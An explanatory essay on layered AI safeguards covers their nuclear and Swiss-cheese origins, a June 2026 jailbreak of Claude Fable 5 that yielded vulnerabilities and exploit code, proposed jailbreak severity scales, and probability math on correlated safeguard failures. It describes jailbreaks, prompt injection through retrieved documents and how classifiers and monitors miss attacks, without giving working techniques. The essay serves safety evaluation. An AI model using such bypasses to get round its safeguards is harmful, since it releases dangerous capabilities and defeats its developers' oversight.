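# Defense in depth: what the failure of one AI safeguard says about the whole system

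## What layered safeguards are and what it means to break one

Defense in depth means protecting a system with several safeguards, so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. The idea came from the military, and nuclear engineers used it for decades before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence. Developers of the most capable AI models now depend on it. They train a model to refuse harmful requests, screen what users send and what the model returns, watch for misuse, and restrict what the model can reach and who can use it. Each safeguard is a *layer*, and a system's layers together are its *stack*.

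If a researcher finds a way past one layer, how much less anyone should trust the whole system depends mainly on what stands behind that layer and whether the other layers share its weakness. The finding may not answer either question.

### What each layer does

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an association of AI developers, catalogs the safeguards its members use or study and the known limits of each. Some safeguards are applied before anyone uses the model. For example, a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, but a user who has the missing knowledge can supply it in the conversation. The other layers are easiest to understand by following a single request.

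An input classifier, a separate program, may first score the request for signs of harm. It evaluates only the user's side of the exchange, so a harmful request that is innocently phrased may pass. The request then goes to the model, which has undergone refusal training. The developer has shown it examples of refusals, or rewarded the answers that human raters preferred, so that it declines harmful requests. This layer is part of the model, so the same network does both the useful work and the refusing. An output classifier then scores the answer. It can catch dangerous content however innocently the user phrased the question, but it cannot distinguish whether the user is a toxicologist or a poisoner.

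A monitor covers a longer stretch of activity, examining many exchanges together or the successive steps of an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools), often after the fact. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment that limits which files, networks and programs the model's actions can touch. It doesn't evaluate what the model writes, so it offers no protection when a user copies out a dangerous paragraph. In account enforcement, the developer verifies users, opens riskier capabilities only to some of them, and suspends accounts with a bad record, but a new account has no record to check.

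These layers do different jobs, and what a failure means depends on the job. In *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) describe nuclear security as a combination of prevention, detection and response. The same division works fairly well for AI. Refusal training and classifiers that block what they flag prevent harm, monitors detect it, and sandboxes and account suspensions limit how far it can go.

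When a preventive layer fails, a harmful answer gets out unless a later layer catches it, and the researcher can usually produce the answer as proof. A detecting layer can fail for a long time without the developer noticing. Its failure releases nothing by itself, but the developer no longer knows when somebody is trying to get past the safeguards, and so loses the chance to close the account or repair another layer. A gap in a sandbox does no harm while the model inside stays within its task, but it can matter more than all the other failures together if the model ever goes through it.

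Developers also relax some layers when others are strong. The Forum notes that a model with stronger trained behavior might need fewer access restrictions. This is sensible, but it makes a break harder to interpret. If a developer relaxed its access rules because refusal training looked strong, a failure of that training also removes the reason for relaxing them. A stack can also fail even when each layer works correctly on its own, because the layers can create new weaknesses together. This is partly why the Forum recommends testing layers in combination as well as singly.

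### From trenches to reactors

In the NRC's *Defense in Depth*, agency historian Thomas Wellock recounts the history of the phrase. In the First World War, the French and German armies tried to prevent a breakthrough by backing the front line with a deep system of connected trenches and strong points. Drouin and colleagues place the idea much earlier in military history and say its purpose is to slow an opponent down with successive lines. In both accounts, the planners allowed for losing the first line.

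Manhattan Project engineers borrowed the metaphor for the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, and backup cooling and power. The backup shutdown system had its own backup, a device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives. A 1957 government study of reactor accidents, which Drouin and colleagues quote, already counted lines of defense in the modern way. It held that the public would face no hazard unless two additional lines also failed. According to Wellock, the phrase "defense in depth" seems to have first appeared at Hanford in 1958. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a 1965 letter to Congress.

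The most quoted version of the principle now comes from the NRC's glossary entry *Defense in depth*, which calls for multiple layers so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon." The entry also requires the layers to be "independent and redundant", which are separate demands. The NRC (2016), in a blog post on its current practice, illustrates redundancy with several pumps in place of one. If those pumps share a power supply, they are redundant but not independent, because a single power cut stops them all. Drouin and colleagues make a similar point with a ship. Four reasonably reliable engines protect it better against total engine failure than one superb engine, and a mixture of engine types protects it better still.

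The NRC's wording passed into AI policy almost unchanged. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) quoted it in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* and urged developers to adopt several independent measures for each high-priority category of safety work. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* cites nuclear power and aerospace as precedents, and describes a stack in which every defense would have to fail before an incident could occur. It adds that each safeguard has its own strengths and gaps. This comes close to claiming that the safeguards are independent, but layers with mostly different gaps may still have a few in common. The claim that every defense would have to fail can also hold only for the layers on the path to a particular harm. A company may have six layers, of which perhaps four stand between a user and a dangerous piece of text.

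### The Swiss cheese model and its holes

Many people who discuss layered safety picture slices of Swiss cheese standing in a row. The image comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, and it descends directly from nuclear engineering. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of the model, traces it to an evening in a pub in 1987, when John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an air-safety investigator, suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese a few years later.

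Reason (2000), in *Human error*, describes the well-known Swiss cheese model, in which each defensive layer is a slice and its weaknesses are holes. Unlike the holes in real cheese, these keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice does not normally cause a bad outcome, but an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Reason identifies two sources of holes. *Active failures* are mistakes and violations by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually brief. *Latent conditions* result from decisions by designers, builders and managers, and may lie dormant for years.

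Under this account, a single break is an ordinary event. The account has greatly helped people look beyond the last person to touch the controls, but it is much less useful for judging a particular break.

Reason's Swiss cheese model contains no probabilities, so nobody can use it to calculate how much protection remains after one slice fails. Whoever draws the diagram chooses the number of slices and the size of the holes. Larouzee and Le Coze quote Reason as saying in 2006 that no crucial experiment could ever refute the model, and that he had never intended it as a scientific model of that kind.

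The picture also doesn't show whether a single cause could open holes in several slices at once. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives an example from surgery. Three checks should stop a surgeon from operating on the wrong side of a patient: the labeling of the X-ray, a mark made on the skin when the surgeon and patient meet, and a review of the records in the operating room. An emergency with an unconscious patient and hurried staff may cause all three to fail together.

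The safety researcher Nancy Leveson goes further and charges that the Swiss cheese model assumes independent barriers. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics look only at the 2000 version, and they have a point. A 1993 version included a separate path by which management decisions weaken the barriers directly. Reason's 2000 article also recalls that the operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another, so those failures were related. But the drawing that became famous no longer showed those paths, as Perneger (2005) points out in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*. Leveson's charge seems fair as a criticism of the drawing, which is what most people remember, but unfair to Reason.

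The third omission, an opponent who acts deliberately, matters most for AI. Reason drew his model for accidents, and in Perneger's summary it directs attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". Unlike a hazard in a hospital, a person who wants a dangerous answer from a chatbot looks for holes in the safeguards and may learn from each failed attempt. The trenches were built against an enemy, but engineers dropped the opponent from the idea when they applied it to accidents. Nuclear security kept the opponent, and a breach of one layer there is supposed to lead the attacker only to the next. With AI misuse, defenders again face an opponent.

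Perneger also tested how well professionals understood the model by surveying 85 people in healthcare quality and safety who said they knew it well. Asked how to make a system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice, although both answers fit the model and respondents could tick as many as they liked. The sample was self-selected and Perneger wrote the answer key himself, so his overall finding (about two thirds of answers "correct", where guessing would give half) deserves some caution. Those limitations don't explain the gap between plugging and adding as easily. People focus on the hole they are looking at, so after a published break the natural response is to patch what the researcher found. That may be right, but it leaves the condition of the other slices as uncertain as before.

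### Terms for judging a break

A *break* is a demonstrated case of a layer failing to stop something it is meant to stop. It is a counterexample to the claim that the layer works, and how much it weakens that claim depends on what exactly was claimed. A single break disproves the claim that a classifier blocks every request of a certain kind, but quite a few breaks can be consistent with the claim that it blocks 99% of them.

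The second claim concerns a *miss rate*, the share of harmful attempts in a stated population that a layer lets through. The rate can vary widely between populations. A classifier might miss 1% of crude requests from casual users but 40% of requests from patient experts, so a developer who publishes the first figure without naming the population has told the public little. A single break shows that the miss rate is above zero, but readers can't estimate the rate unless the researcher also reports the failed attempts.

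Two layers have *independence* when the failure of one leaves the probability of the other's failure unchanged. For layers A and B, and the same population of attempts:

P(B misses, given that A missed) = P(B misses)

The left side is B's *conditional miss rate*, its miss rate on attempts that have already passed A. When the two sides are equal, multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the chance that both fail. When the left side is larger, multiplying underestimates that chance. The extreme case is a *common-cause failure*, in which several layers fail for the same reason, as in the surgical emergency.

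Whether a safeguard counts as broken depends on the standard it has to meet. Under a *worst-case standard*, it passes only if no attempt within a stated class defeats it. The class might be everything a skilled person could try in a month. It needs some limit, because an attacker with unlimited time and access could probably defeat almost anything. Under an *average-case standard*, a safeguard passes if failures are rare enough over the attempts expected in use. One break within the stated class is enough to fail a safeguard under the worst-case standard, but it may make little difference under the average-case standard. A researcher who announces that a safeguard has failed and a developer who replies that it works can therefore both be correct, and they can't resolve their disagreement until they say which standard they mean. The choice of standard depends partly on how severe the harm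 would be. AHRQ observes that even rare cases of wrong-site surgery are unacceptable, and the most serious misuses of AI would be far worse.

A published break of one layer doesn't by itself show whether the whole system is safe. Designers who use defense in depth expect layers to fail, so if one failure were enough to make a system unsafe, every layered system would be unsafe. Still, Reason gives some support for drawing a wider conclusion, since he found that organizations with unusually good safety records generalize from their failures instead of isolating them. The other layers may well still hold, as defense in depth intends, but the researcher may never have tested them. Claiming that they hold therefore requires separate evidence of how well they work and whether they share the weakness that let the researcher past the first.

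## Establishing what was broken: the Claude Fable 5 bypass of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted the entire Claude Fable 5 model, developed by Anthropic, after researchers reported a way past its safeguards. Users lost access for nearly three weeks. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was, and most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. Judging what the failure implies for the other safeguards requires first knowing what failed, which is difficult to establish in this case.

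### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 together with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic intended Fable 5 for general use and gave it a fuller set of safeguards, including refusal training, classifiers that block cybersecurity misuse, and monitoring that looks for patterns of misuse afterward.

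Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Fortune (2026), citing sources familiar with Amazon, reported that the company promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the finding with White House officials during a call about something else. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

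On June 12 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. A US official confirmed the directive, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, Ben Hayum describes the directive as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

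On June 26 the government let some US organizations resume using Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1 with an improved classifier.

### What the government and Amazon have said

Anthropic objected on the day of the directive. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be cause for recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. The company also said that the government's letter gave no specifics about the security concern and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a break.

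The government has published little of its reasoning. CNAS quotes the administration as attributing the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner", which describes the source but not the severity of the break. Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls*, a security vendor's summary, adds that the government published no order describing the directive and has not disclosed how much evidence it required. The decision to lift the controls doesn't establish how severe the break was, because officials may have concluded that it was minor all along or may have been satisfied by the new classifier.

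Amazon has said just as little. Its spokesperson said that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details of those discussions. Fortune (2026) had reported earlier that it was unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative, though an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for feedback. Knowing what prompted the testing would help in judging how hard the researchers looked.

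The most useful independent view could come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the federal government. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive, so a favorable verdict from its staff would be some evidence for the safeguards' strength. But this is Anthropic's account of the researchers' view, and a safeguard can be strong in general and still have failed in the disputed case.

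### What failed and how much it released

Judging the break requires knowing which layers were running and what each was supposed to stop. Amazon's researchers got answers out of the model, so neither the classifiers nor the refusal training had stopped them. Anthropic's statements leave open whether its monitoring detected the sessions, or would have detected an attacker who used the technique at scale. That matters because Anthropic had presented monitoring as the way to quickly detect and shut down whatever got through. Monitoring works by spotting patterns, so a few successful sessions by friendly researchers are little evidence of how well it works.

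Whether a layer has failed also depends on what it was meant to block. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports that another researcher publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5 within days of the launch, and that Anthropic replied that the demonstration had not bypassed its classifiers. Both statements could be true, because a model may give an alarming answer that its developer never designed the classifiers to block. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, for example, do not cover fraud without a hacking element, cheating in games, or attempts to extract the model's standing instructions. An answer in one of those areas might still embarrass the company or break another rule, but it would not show that the cybersecurity classifiers had been bypassed.

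Within that scope, Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a *safety margin*, and it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. A *minor* jailbreak reaches material inside the margin, or sometimes ambiguous material just beyond it. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior, and a *universal* jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classifies every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30, including Amazon's, as minor.

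This seems plausible for the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 identified, but less so for the exploit code. In a later post, Anthropic listed exploit development as a high-risk activity that it expects Fable 5's classifiers to block, and said that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that description, the classifiers were meant to stop at least one of Amazon's results. Anthropic's definition of a minor jailbreak is loose enough to include that result, but the safety margin alone doesn't explain it.

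The better defense is that an attacker did not need Fable 5 to find these vulnerabilities or write the exploit code, if Anthropic's account is right. Anthropic says that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. It also names eight models that attempted the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and says that all eight reproduced it.

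But these tests show only that other models could match what Amazon's researchers obtained, which may be less than the technique could yield. Anthropic's first statement describes the vulnerabilities as relatively simple and already known. Weaker models would match Fable 5 on simple flaws even if the technique also worked on difficult ones. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capability unique to its Mythos-class models, but it gives no success rates and describes no attempt to use the technique on harder targets. That claim and the claim that the break stayed within the minor category both rest on Anthropic's word alone.

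It also matters how widely the technique works, and people don't always mean the same thing by a "universal" jailbreak. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reserves the word for jailbreaks that consistently get past safeguards across a wide variety of harmful queries. CNAS distinguishes techniques that work for one request, for many requests in a single field, and for many requests across several fields. A technique that worked for all hacking requests but no biology requests would belong in the second category, and Anthropic would presumably still call it universal. Reports that testers found "no universal jailbreak" should therefore specify the range of requests the testers tried.

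In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said it had aimed to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 narrow or very expensive to produce. Amazon's jailbreak was probably not expensive. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request and described the technique as simple, according to a separate Fortune (2026) article. A simple technique may still take a long time to discover, but using it takes little skill once it is known. Anthropic's case therefore depends almost entirely on the technique being narrow.

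A break should also be reproducible, because a single screenshot doesn't show whether a technique produces a harmful answer every time or once in 500 tries. Anthropic could evidently run the Amazon technique repeatedly, since it reports that the new classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, it says, the model may give information too limited to help an attacker.

The figure of over 99% covers only attempts that use the specific technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic gives no figure for variations on it. The improvement also makes the classifier flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledges this but does not say how much more often, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement required blocking a large amount of ordinary work.

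In the repaired system, when the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. A blocked user may therefore get much the same answer from the other model. This is consistent with Anthropic's aim to withhold only capabilities that other models lack, but it means that the block rate doesn't measure how much information the classifier keeps from users.

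### Rating how serious a break is

Anthropic attributed part of the trouble to AI developers' lack of an agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Security staff have one for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Anthropic began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version soon after Fable 5 returned.

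The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. To place a jailbreak on the scale, an assessor scores four things and adds up the scores:

- *Capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth*: how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on.
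- *Ease of weaponization*: how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total sets the minimum level. An assessor can assign a higher one, for instance when no fix is likely soon or when the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with other unrepaired findings.

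If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the assessor stops and records it as informational, however easy or widespread it is. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability from December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding it then, when presumably no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same answer would score zero now because every scanner detects Log4Shell. SecurityBrief UK notes in its summary of the draft that a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires.

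This rule makes sense, because a jailbreak that releases only what anyone can already get does little harm. But it makes the rating depend heavily on one judgment about what other models can do. If Moussouris is right that Amazon's technique was simple, it would probably score high for ease of weaponization. That score would count only if Anthropic is wrong that weaker models could do everything the technique released; otherwise, the technique belongs at CJS-0. Outsiders have had less chance to check this claim than any of the others, and Anthropic helped write the scale. An independent laboratory should do the comparison with other models.

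A rating of zero also doesn't mean the layer worked. A classifier that missed a harmless instance of something it was meant to block might miss a dangerous one for the same reason. The developer can reasonably give the repair a low priority, but should still count the break when estimating the classifier's miss rate.

Other rating schemes measure features that Anthropic's draft leaves out. One of the four criteria CNAS proposes is *depth*, which is whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, over a longer conversation, or throughout a long task by an agent. An attack that needs dozens of steps may fail if the jailbreak lasts for only one. 0DIN's earlier *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 40% of its score on how many companies and models a technique affects, 30% on whether it transfers between subjects, and 30% on the quality of the output. It has no separate term for capability gain, so a technique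 that extracted widely available information from every chatbot on the market could score highly, whereas Anthropic would score it at zero. The high score would overstate the immediate danger, but it would alert developers to a weakness that many systems share.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a more formal framework, a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Kumari's *Explained* describes it as a first version of a common method for measuring attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. The system may become widely used because the Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, but it is still too new to rely on.

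### How hard people looked before they found it

Anthropic's draft accounts for search effort only through its discoverability score, which is zero both for a technique that requires months of specialist work and for one that a trusted reporter keeps secret. Effort matters much more for estimating how strong a layer is. A break may release the same answer whether it took an afternoon or a year to find, but many more breaks are likely to remain if it took an afternoon.

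A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a layer is either strong, in which case testers find an average of 0.1 breaks per 1,000 hours, or weak, in which case they find an average of 2. Before testing, an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the layer is weak. These numbers are all invented, and the calculation assumes that testers find breaks at a constant average rate.

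The number of hours testers spend without finding a break is evidence of how strong a layer is. If breaks come at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in *t* hours is e^(−λt). For 500 hours, that chance is about 95% for a strong layer and 37% for a weak one. For 5,000 hours, it is about 61% for a strong layer and 0.005% for a weak one, in which testers should have found about ten breaks by then.

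Then the first break arrives. At any given moment a weak layer is 20 times as likely to yield one, because 2 is 20 times 0.1. Putting the clean hours and the break together gives

odds of "weak" after the first break = (1/9) × 20 × e^(−0.0019*t*)

The fraction 1/9 expresses the 10% starting estimate as odds, and 0.0019 is the difference between the two hourly rates, 0.002 and 0.0001.

| First break after | Chance of "weak" just before the break | Chance of "weak" just after it |
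|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 9.8% | 69% |
| 500 hours | 4.1% | 46% |
| 1,600 hours | 0.5% | 10% |
| 5,000 hours | 0.0008% | 0.02% |

The break multiplies the odds of "weak" by 20 in every row, so the rows differ only because of the clean hours before it. At about 1,600 hours the two effects cancel, and the evaluator is back at the original 10%. If the first break comes later than that, the evaluator should trust the layer more than before testing began, because a weak layer would almost certainly have broken sooner.

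A report needs to include the time of the first break. Suppose a developer discloses only that 5,000 hours of testing produced at least one break. Under the same assumptions, the chance that the safeguard is weak is then about 22%, roughly a thousand times higher than if the developer had reported that the first break came at the very end. If researchers publish no log of their failed attempts, readers don't even know the total hours.

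Anthropic says that internal and external testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. That record does not cover narrower jailbreaks. CNAS reports, citing Anthropic's documentation for the model, that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Amazon's finding reached the White House two days after the launch. It would be wrong to treat a narrow break as the first failure in thousands of hours of testing.

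The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption of a constant discovery rate. Testers may find less over time as they use up their easy ideas, or more as they learn. Every change to a classifier also means that earlier hours were spent testing a different system. New attack methods can raise the rate abruptly, and this appears to have happened in 2026. CNAS recounts that in January Anthropic reported no universal jailbreaks after more than 1,700 hours of testing one of its defenses. With the invented rates above, that result alone would cut the chance of "weak" from 10% to about 0.4%. In February AISI developed a more powerful search method, and in April its testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in only six hours. GPT-5.5 is a different system, so this doesn't refute Anthropic's result, but hours of testing with older methods are now less reassuring.

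Suppose that 4,500 of the 5,000 clean hours in the example went into methods that could never have found a break in either kind of layer. Those hours provide no evidence, so the evaluator is left with the 500-hour answer of 46%. Even when all the hours count, 0.02% is too confident an estimate for practical use, because it assumes that only two kinds of layer are possible, and a real layer's rate might fall between theirs.

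Money can be a better measure of effort than hours, since software can now do much of the searching. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organization FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical test conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while the testers did not succeed against Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows only that the effort they made was not enough, and AI Frontiers describes a universal jailbreak that did obtain help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

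## Recalculating the risk that every layer fails

Once an evaluator knows which layer failed, and on which attempts, the next task is to estimate how likely a harmful attempt now is to get past every layer. The usual shortcut is to multiply the layers' miss rates as if the layers failed independently. Even when they don't, this is worth doing first because it shows how much each layer contributes and gives a baseline to correct.

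### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose a harmful request has to get past three independent layers, which miss 10%, 5% and 2% of harmful attempts. The *product rule* gives the chance that all three miss:

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001

One attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If a break then makes one layer useless, that layer's miss rate rises to 100% and no longer lowers the product.

| Layer lost | Share of attempts that now succeed | Increase in risk |
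|---|---|---|
| The one that misses 10% | 0.1% | 10 times |
| The one that misses 5% | 0.2% | 20 times |
| The one that misses 2% | 0.5% | 50 times |

Losing the strongest layer raises the risk most, because losing a layer multiplies the risk that every layer fails by one divided by that layer's miss rate. A developer that says two of its three layers still work therefore tells readers little about the risk unless it also identifies the layer that failed.

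Most breaks don't disable a layer for everybody. Suppose that 10% of attempts use the break in the 2% layer, while the other 90% go on as before. That layer now misses 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 2% = 11.8% of attempts, and the whole stack misses about 0.059%, almost six times the original risk. Attempts that use the break account for 0.05 of those 0.059 percentage points, so the risk depends mostly on how many people know about the break, and publication can change that number quickly. The calculation also assumes that people who use the break are no better than anyone else at passing the other two layers. That seems optimistic, since someone who has made the effort to learn a bypass is probably more capable than the average user.

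The rates also have to match the kind of attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies the product rule to an imaginary insurance company's AI assistant, using rates chosen for illustration. When a user openly tells the assistant to ignore its rules, the model refuses 60% of the time, an input classifier stops 70% of attempts and an output filter stops 50%, so 6% get through. When the hostile instruction is in a document that the assistant retrieves, the model alone lets 80% of attempts through. Adding the input classifier lowers this only to 76%, because the classifier doesn't check the document, and adding the output filter lowers it to 42%. Separating the model that reads untrusted documents from the model that holds permissions then lowers it to 4.2%.

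In this example, losing the input classifier would raise the first risk from 6% to 20% and hardly change the second. An evaluator who averaged the risks from the two kinds of attack would get a figure that is not accurate for either.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the techniques add nothing. The individual failure rates are the same in both cases, so testing each technique separately cannot show which case a developer is in.

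### When the same requests are hard for every layer

Layers can fail together even if they share no parts and don't affect each other. The standard explanation comes from work on critical software in the 1980s. Engineers hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions to the same specification, assuming the versions would fail independently. In a NASA memorandum, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that this assumption holds only under a very unlikely condition.

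Their argument starts from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call this the *difficulty* of the input. For AI safeguards, *x* is a harmful request and θ(*x*) is the chance that a layer misses it. Suppose two layers have the same difficulty function, and that for any particular request their failures really are independent. Then both miss request *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the requests people send gives

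P(both miss) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the product rule's estimate, and the second is its error. The second term is a variance, which can't be negative, so the mean of the squared difficulty is always at least the square of the mean. The two are equal only when every request is equally hard.

Two layers might each miss 1% of requests on average. If all requests are equally hard, 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of them get past both layers. But if 2% of requests are hard, and each layer misses half of those and none of the easy ones, then 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5%, get past both. Each layer's average miss rate is still 1%, but the combined miss rate is 50 times the product rule's answer.

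The conditional miss rate explains the gap. Dividing the joint rate by the first layer's miss rate gives 0.5% ÷ 1% = 50%, so a request that has passed the first layer has an even chance of passing the second. Only hard requests ever get through, so the first layer's failure shows that the request is hard, but it doesn't cause the second layer to fail. If the evaluator already knew which request it was, the first failure would provide no further information about the second layer.

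Eckhardt and Lee give a milder example with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another it has a 60% chance. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, and both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The error is small because the variance (0.01) is much smaller than the square of the mean (0.25). With good safeguards, the variance can be the larger of the two. In the example of the hard requests, the mean miss rate of 1% has a square of 0.0001, while the variance is 0.0049. The product rule can therefore be most wrong for strong layers, whose miss rates developers are most tempted to multiply.

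The same memorandum works through a case in which no input is very hard. About 99% of inputs never cause a failure, and even the worst ones defeat only 10% of the programs that teams might write. A single version fails twice in 10,000 runs. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would be enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, it takes seventeen. They made up this distribution of difficulty because they had no data on the real one. A majority vote also differs from a stack of safeguards in which only one layer has to catch the problem, so the seventeen doesn't carry over to AI safeguards. Still, the example shows that a few moderately hard inputs can make an estimate that assumes independence far too low.

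Littlewood and colleagues describe a closer parallel, a protection system that works as long as either of its two programs works. In their invented example, a program fails on 0.58% of demands. The product rule predicts that two programs will fail together on about 0.0034% of demands, but they do so on 0.37%. Adding the second program therefore removes only about a third of the failures.

Dependence also changes how much the risk rises when a layer is lost. Add a third layer of the same kind to the example with 2% hard requests. The chance that all three miss is 0.02 × 0.5³, or 0.25%, and a break that disables one doubles it to 0.5%. Under the product rule, the same break would raise the risk a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 10,000. The relative increase is smaller in the dependent stack because the third layer had only halved the risk. In absolute terms, the break adds more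 risk to the dependent stack, 0.25 percentage points compared with about 0.01 in the independent one.

All of these figures assume that 2% of requests are hard, but that share depends on who is sending the requests as well as on the layers. If attackers learned which requests were hard and sent only those, the two-layer stack would miss 25% of their attempts.

Eckhardt and Lee's result concerns only the average over all the versions that teams might have written, so a particular pair can do better or worse. They point out that two programs whose failing inputs don't overlap will never fail together. Littlewood and colleagues add that the difficulty function is almost impossible to estimate in practice, because that would take a large number of independently written programs. So an evaluator can't use the formula to calculate the joint miss rate of a real stack. The result does establish that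 building layers separately is no evidence that they fail separately, and that somebody has to measure how often they fail together.

### Layers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that everyone finds the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If a developer deliberately builds two layers by different methods, each has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the formula becomes

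P(both miss) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance measures whether requests that are hard for one layer also tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so if each layer is strong where the other is weak, the two can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose again that each layer finds 2% of requests hard and misses half of those, but that the two sets of hard requests may differ. The joint miss rate then depends on the overlap:

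| Share of layer A's hard requests that are also hard for layer B | Both layers miss |
|---|---|
| All | 0.5% |
| Half | 0.25% |
| One in fifty | 0.01% |
| None | 0% |

The third row matches the product rule. Chance alone would produce an overlap of one in fifty, since 2% of all requests are hard for layer B. The layers do better than independence only if they overlap less than that. When the overlap falls to one half, the stack still misses 25 times as much as it would under the product rule.

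Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application, and thought better-than-independent layers might remain a mathematical curiosity. But they regarded Eckhardt and Lee's case as the pessimistic extreme, because what is hard for one team or method will always differ somewhat from what is hard for another. Most real pairs of layers probably fail together more often than the product rule predicts, but less often than two copies of one design.

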